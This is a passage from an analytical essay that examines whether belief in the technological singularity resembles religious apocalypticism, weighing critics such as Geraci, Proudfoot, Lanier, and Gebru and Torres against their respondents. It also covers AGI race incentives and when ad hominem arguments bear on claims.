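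Many evangelical Protestants, especially in the United States, expect the Rapture, when Christ will take true believers up from the earth and leave everyone else to years of disaster. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod applied the word to the singularity in *The Cassini Division* (1998), whose narrator mocks people who have given up their human bodies. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi's review of the novel, quotes the phrase as "the Rapture for nerds".

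MacLeod usually gets the credit for the phrase, but he may not have invented it. In the online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), his fellow novelist Charles Stross said that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where.

Stross had helped to spread the phrase himself. In an article that Canavan (2008) quoted on a blog, he credited it to MacLeod and complained that other novelists had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". In 2008 the law professor Richard Dooling published *Rapture for the Geeks*, and in 2012 Stross and Cory Doctorow gave a comic novel the title *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Doctorow nevertheless found parts of the singularity story as exciting as its promoters did, and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater".

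In 2016 Eden complained that people were dismissing concerns about the risks of AI as "Rapture of the Nerds" nonsense, as if there were nothing to debate. The phrase had started as a joke about people who hoped to live for ever in machines, but by then it was also used against people who feared that machines might kill everyone.

### The scholarly case

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robotics. The writers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to be transformed so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson trace the pattern to texts such as the Book of Revelation, Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, and two Jewish works, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, people need to escape biological life, and computing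 provides the new world and the new bodies.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks the likeness is inherited. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, he attributes the belief in uploading to "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", and adds that different attitudes to robots are common in Japan. If technology alone inspired these hopes, one would expect to find them in Japan too, where there are so many robots. But Japan differs from the United States in much besides religion, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) argues more specifically that in Hinduism and Buddhism personality does not carry over from one life to the next, whereas Kurzweil, like the religions of the Near East, promises that the same mind will go on.

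Other writers have looked for the people who might have passed these ideas on. They most often name Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He taught that evolution was drawing human minds together and would end in their union with God, at what he called the Omega Point. In her essay *God in the Machine* (2017), O'Gieblyn, who had lost her evangelical faith, describes first reading Kurzweil in 2006. Fisher and Severini credit her later work with showing strong resemblances between Teilhard and the singularity's supporters, and perhaps a direct historical link. The evidence for a link to Kurzweil is mostly resemblance, but the link to the physicist Frank Tipler is certain, because he borrowed the term "Omega Point" for his theory that computers in the far future will resurrect everyone who has ever lived.

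Stross proposed an earlier ancestor, Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian who wanted science to raise the dead. In the discussion thread *Charlie Stross: Federov’s Rapture*, a reader replied, "Pythagoras was a vegetarian; does it follow that all geometers must be vegetarians?"

The philosopher John Gray places Kurzweil in a longer line of people who looked to science for what religion could no longer provide. His book *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) is mainly about Victorian researchers who collected supposed messages from the dead, and about the Bolsheviks who embalmed Lenin, some of whom hoped science would defeat death. The Victorians included eminent scientists and philosophers who believed they were following the evidence. Gray's history is a good warning against trusting a promise of immortality just because clever people make it.

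In *Software Immortals*, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2012) asks whether the promises of the singularity make sense. She calls the views of Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom "techno-supernaturalism". In these views the soul is a program, and future machines give people the immortality that God once promised. Bostrom writes of a "surpassing bliss" that no human can imagine. Proudfoot compares this with the teaching of the twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the life to come.

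All this depends on what Kurzweil calls patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does. Suppose somebody runs two copies of Anna's mind after she dies, one on the internet and one in a robot near a distant star. If each copy is Anna, they are the same person despite leading separate lives. If neither is, Anna is dead. Kurzweil also promises endless improvement, but a person who is only a pattern seems to end when the pattern changes.

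Proudfoot considers the possibility that identity comes in degrees. It could then be half true that each copy is Anna and completely false that the copies are the same person as each other. This removes the contradiction but leaves unexplained what it would mean to half survive.

Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but remains a patternist. Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding. The comparison is a little harsh, since philosophers often keep a theory with unsolved problems when its rivals have problems too. Her objections to immortality are still serious, but they don't affect the idea of an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require anyone to survive as software.

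Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, compare the evidence for the singularity with the evidence for miracles. They call both kinds of event "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed", and think people can believe in such events in only three ways: as rationalists, who have a valid argument with premises that are at least probable; as empiricists, who rely on what someone has directly perceived; or as fideists, who believe with little or no evidence. They conclude that people who expect superintelligent machines within a century are fideists. One of their arguments, a variant of Bringsjord's reply to Chalmers, is that human minds may compute things that no ordinary computer can.

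The category of weighty, unseen and remote things is much too wide to show anything about religion, since it also includes the climate of 2100. The standard for rationalists is odd too. An argument like Chalmers's would meet it if each of his three premises were 60 per cent likely given the ones before, even though the chance of all three being true would be only about 22 per cent. How probable the singularity is matters more than which of three groups its believers belong to.

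The book printed replies to the chapter. Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future must consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some scenarios were "somewhat fideistic", because entrepreneurs with no such faith would have fewer failures but miss or delay many innovations. Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity, answered that cognitive science gives no reason to think brains surpass ordinary computers. He compared the belief that they do to the old belief in an immaterial soul, which was much the same accusation the critics had made against him.

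### Which versions the comparison fits

Critics usually draw the comparison with Kurzweil, but the four main authors promise very different things.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Vinge | Good | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent break in history | Yes, in 2045 | Yes, by 2030 | Yes, probably before 2000 | A break, but perhaps centuries away |
| Escape from the body | Yes | Possible | No | Possible |
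| Victory over death | Yes | Possible, but troubling | No | Possible |
| Return of the dead | In part | No | No | Possible |
| A chosen group | No | Feared, not promised | No | No |

A break in history is the only feature that all four versions of the singularity share, but it is also the least distinctively religious, since the industrial revolution was one too. In apocalyptic writing God ends the old world, whereas in all four versions people and their machines do. According to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council in 2026, stories about AI, like religious ones, put a period of upheaval before paradise. Kurzweil, however, expects life to improve fairly steadily until 2045, though he warns of dangers.

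Kurzweil expects "software-based humans" to live on the internet and project bodies whenever they want them, so they would have many bodies rather than none. This is closer to Paul's promise of a new "spiritual body" than to the idea of a soul without a body. Tipler calls Paul's phrase "completely accurate" as a description of a simulated body.

Vinge fits the religious reading poorly, because he describes an ending without promising salvation. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* describes his 1993 paper as "about the end of the world" and calls the singularity science fiction's "Faith-Based Initiative". But Vinge thought the human race might die out. He allowed that people might instead live as long as the universe, and this troubled him too, because a mind that never grew would end up like a repeating tape, and one that grew enough would have little in common with the person it had once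 been.

Most of Proudfoot's evidence about the return of the dead comes from Moravec and Tipler. Moravec imagined "superintelligent archaeologists" reconstructing past people from traces scattered around the solar system. Proudfoot objects that the same traces would fit many different pasts, and that such machines might have no more interest in us than we have in millipedes. Kurzweil hopes to recreate his father from the records he left, but doesn't forecast a general resurrection.

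After setting out his argument for the singularity, Chalmers discusses uploading and suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct people from their writings and recordings. He jokes that his own paper might encourage it to reconstruct him. The three premises of that argument don't depend on any of this.

The Rapture joke fits the last feature worst. A book extract in ThePrint describes apocalyptic writing as separating "us from them", the children of light from the children of darkness. In the Rapture, Christ takes only believers, but people can benefit from Kurzweil's singularity without believing in it, and he expects falling prices to bring those benefits to almost everyone. The nearest thing to a last judgement is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010, in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help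 create it. None of the four authors in the table holds anything like this view.

The religious reading therefore fits Moravec and Tipler best, Kurzweil well, and Good hardly at all. Showing that Kurzweil's hopes resemble Christian ones does not address Good's argument.

### Likeness, motive and truth

Critics often conflate three claims: that the singularity is structured like a religious story, that people believe in it for religious reasons, and that it is therefore false.

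Kurzweil himself describes the singularity in religious terms. Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He expects the universe to become conscious in the last of his six epochs, and calls this "about as close to God as I can imagine". He calls giving up our biology "an essentially spiritual undertaking". But he considers death a tragedy, and thinks older religions made excuses for it by saying that it gives life meaning.

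The likeness doesn't prove that one story came from the other. Religions promise what people want, and people develop technology to get what they want, so the two would overlap even without any borrowing. Cataract surgery, for example, gives sight to the blind, as Jesus does in the Gospels, but that isn't evidence that surgeons got the idea there. Some theologians also find the likeness shallow. According to Geraci and Robinson, Noreen Herzfeld saw that digital technologies might offer advantages like those religions promise, but thought advocates of a posthuman future were at odds with most of what Christians mean by transcendence.

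The claim about motives needs evidence about particular people. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist who replied to Proudfoot's chapter, thought it obvious that religion had inspired these ideas. He described Tipler as a devout Catholic, and argued that even a firm atheist can't avoid the influence of a belief as widespread as the afterlife. Proudfoot suggests that the singularity may be a treatment for the fear of death, an idea that researchers can test. Kurzweil acknowledged apparent similarities with religion in 2005, but said he had begun studying technology trends to time the release of his inventions, not to find a substitute for faith.

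People can be wrong about their own motives, so Kurzweil's word doesn't settle the matter. But except in cases like Tipler's, Kurzweil's critics mostly infer the motive from the resemblance to religion, which is even weaker evidence.

The pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia replied in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011) that the singularity is the opposite of religion because it rests on confidence in human abilities, not on faith in supernatural ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that singularitarians believe in miracles, but it doesn't answer Gray, because the people he wrote about also had great confidence in science.

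The most careful critics don't claim that the forecast is false. Proudfoot says in a footnote that explaining the belief by the fear of death does not falsify it, and Bringsjord and colleagues say they are not concluding that the singularity won't happen. The Kenyon Review's essay is less careful. It begins by saying that to ask whether Kurzweil's idea is true is to "mistake the nature of prophecy", but it ends by calling the idea "religious silliness", which implies that it is false.

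An idea can resemble religion without being false, as the history of cosmology shows. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The theory sounded like Genesis, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who rejected it, suspected that religion was part of its appeal. But the discovery of radiation left over from the early universe, announced in 1965, persuaded most physicists that the universe had a hot, dense beginning.

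### Counting failed prophecies

Likeness to religion can count against a forecast in one legitimate way, through the base rate, which is the proportion of similar predictions that have come true. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers later settled on 22 October 1844. Hal Lindsey, a best-selling evangelical author whom Cole-Turner (2012) discusses alongside Kurzweil, suggested in 1970 that the end might come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. The broadcaster Harold Camping announced the Rapture for 21 May 2011. These predictions all failed, as has every other prediction of the end whose date has passed.

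Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. After s successes in n attempts, it gives the next attempt a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. If a hundred predictions have failed and none has succeeded, the next has a 1 in 102 chance of success, or about 1 per cent.

A person who accepts this base rate still has to consider the evidence about computers. If that evidence were fifty times as likely to turn up in a world heading for a singularity as in one that isn't, the odds would rise from 1:101 to 50:101, a probability of about one in three.

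A bigger difficulty is deciding which predictions are similar. A defender of the singularity could compare it with Leo Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which came soon after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of power from atoms as "moonshine". The first atomic bombs exploded twelve years later. But it is unfair to choose Szilard because he was right, or Miller because he was wrong. A fair comparison requires choosing the class of predictions before checking the results, including its successes as well as its failures, and defining it by features that affect whether predictions come true.

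How someone arrived at a prediction is one such feature. Miller worked from scripture, while Good reasoned about what a machine could do if it were better than people at designing machines. A promise of eternal life may be another, because people tend to ask for less evidence when they badly want to believe something. This suggests a different reference class for each part of the forecast. Kurzweil's claims about immortality belong with earlier promises that science was about to defeat death, which have a very poor record, and Good's intelligence explosion belongs with engineers' forecasts about what machines will be able to do, whose record is mixed.

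Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that people can look back on has failed, however great the danger was. This reasoning doesn't excuse failed predictions of the Rapture or of a happy singularity, since people would have noticed either event.

The record of singularity predictions is too short to be much use in judging the next one. Bringsjord and colleagues list four predicted dates. Good's deadline of 2000 and the date of 2021 that Yudkowsky gave in 1996 have both passed. Vinge's range ends in 2030, which they also give as Kurzweil's date for machines more intelligent than people. After two failures in two attempts, Laplace's rule would give the next prediction a one in four chance, but a sample of two is too small to make that estimate reliable.

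A missed date also doesn't show that the event will never happen. Turing predicted that by about 2000 computers would imitate people well in conversation, and Bringsjord and colleagues say this prediction fell "completely flat". That was true when they wrote, but in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing's prediction came true about twenty-five years late, while Miller's has still not come true in any form.

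## The singularity read as ideology and self-interest

Other critics focus more on the effects of believing in the singularity than on what it resembles. They ask who gains when people accept that machines will soon take control of the course of history, and how believers behave as a result.

### Lanier on technology that seems to drive itself

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made this criticism from inside the computer industry. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attributes to many of his colleagues six beliefs that he calls "cybernetic totalism". The first five are that information patterns are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity, and that faster hardware makes computers better as well as quicker. The sixth is a version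 of the singularity, in which computers overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

Lanier objects mainly that believers treat technology as if it acted on its own. He expected huge and sudden changes too, but thought they would be "the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". In Turing's test, a machine succeeds if a judge can't tell it from a person. Turing took this to mean that the machine had risen to the human level, but Lanier points out that the person may have sunk to the machine's. For example, Americans borrow money they don't need because credit-rating programs give higher ratings to people who borrow, and then everyone trusts the ratings.

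This account explains well how people hand decisions over to a bad program, but it can't explain a machine that finds mistakes in physicists' calculations, as GPT-6 Astra did in 2026.

Lanier also thought the forecast was wrong, because software was not keeping up with hardware. His old laptop had taken about an hour to index its files, while a far faster one ten years later took all night, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the computer's ability to read it. He wrote that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software that could design its own successors. He was right to doubt the date of 2020, but by 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research. His point about responsibility still holds, since people who build a machine that can improve itself are just as responsible for it as people who build one that can't.

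Lanier most feared a gulf between the richest people and everyone else. If software stayed bad, treatments to stop ageing would stay expensive, and the few who could afford them might become "virtual Gods to the rest of us". Kurzweil expects falling prices to prevent this. By Lanier's reasoning, better software makes Kurzweil's outcome more likely, though Lanier thought better software would also make biological weapons cheap.

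Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, where he agreed with Lanier that subjective experience matters. In a comment in Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, a self-described extropian who signed as "dk" was less polite, summing up the manifesto as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded." Lanier does mock his opponents, but dk's summary does not address his argument about software.

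Fisher and Severini find the habit Lanier complained of in a more recent book, *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman avoids Kurzweil's talk of cosmic purpose, but they say he turns technology into a "Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". Elsewhere he explains progress by demand, costs and the incentives of chief executives. These explanations are better, and they make progress look less inevitable because governments can change incentives.

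The computer scientist Timnit Gebru says in a TIME profile that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this helps to hide the AI industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries.

### The TESCREAL thesis

According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics. They made their full case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024). They wanted to explain why so many rich companies are trying to build AGI when, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* stresses, nobody agrees on what AGI is.

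Gebru and Torres begin by grouping seven movements.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of posthuman minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
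| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | The distant future is one of the most important considerations in ethics |

Some of these seem to have little to do with godlike machines. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports the reply from Torres and other scholars that many rationalists and effective altruists were debating the dangers and promises of AI long before the subject became mainstream. Longtermism also grew out of effective altruism.

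Gebru and Torres then trace the bundle to eugenics. In the early twentieth century, British and American eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and many American states sterilised people by force. The biologist Julian Huxley, who became president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later, genetic technology offered parents a way to choose their children's traits without state coercion, which Gebru and Torres call a second wave of eugenics. They place modern transhumanism in this wave and connect the other movements to eugenics through transhumanism.

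They also claim that the eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, these prejudices lead to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability. They are critical of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) explains that they don't think matching AI to the values of Silicon Valley's engineers would make anyone safe.

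They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than on a supposedly all-knowing system. An engineer can test an X-ray-reading program on a large set of X-rays, but nobody can list everything a general system might have to do.

This engineering argument is the strongest part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history. Gebru's earlier work supports it. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. They could measure the bias because the task was so narrow. But their study weakens the link between AGI and discrimination, since these companies had produced discriminatory software without trying to build AGI. Carelessness about training data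 is a more likely cause than any idea inherited from Huxley.

The historical link also has a gap. Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 but the movement to the late 1980s, so Huxley's use of the word doesn't by itself show that the later transhumanists got their ideas from him. Globaia also says that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. This qualification is sensible, but it means Gebru and Torres have to show that the people who set the companies' goals hold the ideas, even if most employees don't.

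### The replies

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, thinks the acronym refers to something real. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan imagines explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree on voting, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen similarly share assumptions despite their disagreement. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people whom AI could save will die if it is delayed, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will get very strange very soon. Brennan objects, however, that Torres treats everyone who takes part in this debate as a believer in all seven movements, when an effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

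Torres also accuses the movements of being ready to sacrifice living people for an imagined paradise. Much of the evidence comes from thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs many certain deaths. Brennan answers that moral philosophers argue about repugnant cases all the time, and that longtermists usually treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity linked to effective altruism, consistently advises against harmful jobs. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* presents Sam Bankman-Fried, the fraudulent founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the embodiment of longtermism. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Their condemnation doesn't prove that his beliefs played no part in the fraud, but his case alone is poor evidence about the movement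 as a whole.

Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". People who think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. Brennan is right when the risk is large, but not when it is small. Suppose a charity can either save 10,000 people for certain or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. If it counts only the eight billion people alive, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average, so the first is better. If it also counts a trillion future people, the second saves about a million and is much better. But Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Anyone who believes that has enough reason to worry about AI even if they count only people alive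 today.

Brennan also objects to Torres's own proposals, which have included slowing or halting technological innovation. For most of history about half of all children died before they were 15, whereas 96 per cent now survive, and many disabled people depend on technology to stay alive. This is a serious objection to halting innovation, but not to the 2024 paper, whose only proposal is that AI researchers stick to defined tasks.

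James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They also discussed the acronym's faults in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). The charge of conspiracy theory is too strong, because the TESCREAL paper doesn't allege a secret plan. But Hughes is a counterexample to the idea of one ideology, since a person can want longer lives and better minds for everyone and still oppose the companies that promise them. He has long argued for a democratic transhumanism that would make enhancement available to everyone, and the podcast presents the two men's views as an alternative to "bourgeois futurism".

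*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the historical method against Gebru and Torres. It traces their own language to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments about determinism and postmillennialism, the belief that Christians will bring about a golden age before Christ returns. If questionable origins were enough to discredit an idea, they would discredit the ideas of both sides.

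In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, published in The Free Press, Avital Balwit of Anthropic answers critics who think AI workers are looking for a substitute God. She says that most of these workers are materialists who find plenty of meaning in their work, though some fear what they are making. She is well placed to describe her colleagues, but Gebru and Torres's explanation depends more on founders and funders. One funder, Andreessen, accepted the label and put "TESCREAList" in his X profile.

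### From what will happen to what people should do

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues more broadly that Silicon Valley's leaders believe in a kind of technological salvation, in which every problem is technical, their companies will grow forever, and they can feel free of ordinary limits, including moral ones. He also thinks many of their forecasts are wrong, partly because exponential trends end, though this argument, like Modis's objection to Kurzweil, doesn't establish when they will end.

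The political scientist Henry Farrell reviewed Becker's book for the website Lawfare in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). Farrell notes that Becker opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include "perfect health, immortality". Profit does not easily explain Yudkowsky's beliefs, because he wants the industry to stop its main project. He fits Becker's claim about shared fantasies better, since he wants much of the future that the companies promise but thinks they will kill everyone before it arrives.

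TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) starts from the idea that everyone has an eschatology, a set of beliefs about where things are heading. Its two political examples are Zohran Mamdani, who thinks people can build a better future with free childcare and buses, and Stephen Miller, who thinks they have lost a good future and can recover it by closing the border. In both cases "your eschatology shapes your ethics", because each man's view of the future implies what people should do now.

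A forecast can't justify a course of action without values. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* separates descriptive claims, about what will happen, from normative ones, about what should. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly considers digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Yudkowsky also expects machines to replace people if nobody stops the companies building them, but he regards this as the worst thing that could happen. They make similar forecasts and draw opposite conclusions about what to do, so objecting to Page's values is not in itself a reason to doubt his forecast.

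### Who is supposed to profit

Andreessen accused the people who warn about AI of self-interest in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* and compared them to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers supported it because they made money when legal sellers had to close. In the passage that Fisher and Severini quote, Andreessen's bootleggers are "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so the regulation he opposes could cost him money.

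Critics of the whole AI industry say that its warnings of doom work as advertising. In 2026 a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly questioned the claim. It says the industry has cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that warnings of doom flatter the inventors as much as promises of paradise do. In Opinio Juris' *Conjuring the End* (2025), Elke Schwarz argues that those who warn of doom and those who promise paradise both have enormous capital behind them, and therefore great influence over how everyone else pictures the future.

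The promises attract the same suspicion. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, the essayist Sam Kahn discusses Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. Musk sells cars, space flights and AI, and Kahn compares him to a preacher who announces the millennium and then asks for donations. Kahn also sees no particular reason to think AI will abolish money. This objection, unlike the comparison, bears on whether Musk is right, and it would apply equally to someone with nothing to sell.

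On these accounts, optimism helps sales, fear adds prestige, and calls for regulation benefit established companies. But if self-interest can explain every possible statement, it gives no reason to doubt one more than another. Statements people make against their own interest are more useful evidence. Coxon gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the danger. Profit is a poor explanation of what they said, although neither of them is necessarily right.

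Profit cannot explain where the idea came from. In a 2025 Associated Press story carried by the National Catholic Reporter, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, said that the fantasy had not been making much money twenty years earlier. Good had no AI company to promote in 1965, and neither did Vinge in 1993. Commercial interest may still explain why so many people hear about the singularity now, because companies that need huge investments have good reason to publicise it.

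### How belief feeds a race

Fisher and Severini see the competition Vinge described as a reason to be careful about calling superhuman intelligence inevitable. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to think it was.

In an invented example, two equally capable companies are each deciding whether to spend $200 billion on building AGI, and the first to succeed will gain $10 trillion. Each has an even chance of being first if AGI is possible, so the expected gain from entering the race is $5 trillion multiplied by the probability that it is possible. A company that puts this probability at 1 per cent expects to gain $50 billion and stays out. One that puts it at 10 per cent expects $500 billion and goes ahead. The break-even point is 4 per cent, and the decision depends on what the company believes, whether or not it is right.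 If one company drops out on principle, the other is sure to be first if AGI is possible, and its break-even point falls to 2 per cent.

OpenAI's history fits this pattern. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two helped found OpenAI that December. Altman later said that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had influenced the decision to start the company and had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Warnings about AI, like promises about it, can therefore speed up its development if people accept that the technology is coming but not that they should refrain from building it.

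La Nación's September 2026 column *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis* accepts that wanting to get there before an irresponsible rival isn't absurd. But it says this doesn't fully explain why the industry's leaders seem so relaxed about the apocalypse, and also points to their hopes of escaping death or leaving the Earth. Altman has said he assumes that his brain will be uploaded to the cloud. Someone who expects to live forever if things go well may accept a risk to everyone that other people would refuse.

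These are all arguments that the belief has bad effects, not that the forecast is wrong. A rumour that a bank is about to fail does harm, but it can also come true because depositors believe it and withdraw their money. Lanier called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", but a self-fulfilling prophecy does come true. If belief in AGI brings in the money and talent needed to build it, Fisher and Severini's argument gives a reason to think the forecast is more likely to be true. Investment cannot, however, produce a machine that is physically impossible.

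The safety research that fear of AI has inspired is not evidence that the danger is real either, because a false belief can have good effects.

Fisher and Severini hope that doubts about whether AGI is inevitable will give governments room to act. A government that thinks AGI is either impossible or unstoppable has no reason to try to regulate it. So both the companies' critics and the researchers who want governments to slow development need people to believe that AGI is possible and that the decision to build it is still open.

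## When personal criticism bears on an argument, and how often critics relied on it

Critics have said that people who believe in the singularity fear death, want money, or are still influenced by Christianity. These claims don't show that the belief is false, but they are sometimes relevant. Philosophers who study argument understand fairly well when facts about a speaker matter, and their work helps in judging how much critics of the singularity relied on such facts.

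### Kinds of personal attack

Logicians call an argument against the person an *ad hominem*. In 1690, John Locke used the term for the respectable practice of showing people what follows from their own principles. It now usually means attacking the person who makes a claim instead of answering the claim. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished several types, three of which are common in disputes about the singularity.

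An abusive ad hominem is the inference that someone's argument is bad because their character is bad. Gary Marcus came close to this in 2026 when he accused Altman of aping Musk, though he also had other arguments.

A circumstantial ad hominem points to a conflict between what people say and what they do. In Walton's standard example, a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers, "But you smoke." The child would be wrong to conclude that smoking is safe, but could fairly ask whether the parent believes the advice. Similarly, people who warn that AI could kill everyone while building it give others a reason to doubt their sincerity, but their sincerity does not affect how dangerous AI is.

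Walton analysed the charge of bias as an argument with two premises: a biased person is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides, and this person is biased. The conclusion, that this person is less likely to have considered both sides, is about how they handled the evidence, not whether their claim is true. Walton thought such arguments are often reasonable, provided that people use them to reduce their trust in a speaker and not to refute what the speaker says.

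The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst objected to personal attacks for a different reason. They regard an argument as a joint attempt to settle a disagreement, and their first rule is that neither side may stop the other from putting forward or questioning a view. By this standard, calling people cranks is wrong mainly because it denies them a place in the discussion.

A genetic argument is about where a belief came from, so it can apply to millions of people at once. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel warned against the "genetic fallacy" in a 1934 logic textbook. The usual example is the German chemist August Kekulé, who said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed by a fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Because a dream is no evidence about benzene, the idea's origin would have been a good reason not to believe it if nothing else had supported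 it. But chemists tested the idea in the laboratory, so its origin stopped mattering.

The force of a genetic argument depends on what other support the belief has. Erik Sofge wrote in *Popular Science* that the singularity was a faith-based idea taken from science fiction. The futurist George Dvorsky gave two replies in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the novelist Ramez Naam. He said that speculative fiction has predictive power, and that technology could escape human understanding and control. The first reply defends the source, which is risky because science fiction has also predicted many things that never happened. The second is better because, if he can support it, the idea's origin doesn't matter.

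### When it matters who is speaking

Facts about a speaker matter most when we have only the speaker's word. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain company has built a machine able to design its own successor. An engineer at the company then says it has. There is a 90 per cent chance that she would say so if it were true, and a 30 per cent chance that she would say so even if it were false, because engineers can be overconfident.

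In 100 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 20, and she would make it in 18 of those. It would be false in 80, and she would make it in 24 of those. She would therefore make the claim 42 times and be right in 18 of them, so her statement raises the probability that it is true from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent.

Now suppose the outsider learns that she is about to sell shares in the company, and that she would have made the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true. She would then make it in 18 of the 20 true cases and 72 of the 80 false ones. The claim would therefore be true in 18 of the 90 cases in which she makes it, or 20 per cent, the same probability the outsider gave it before hearing her.

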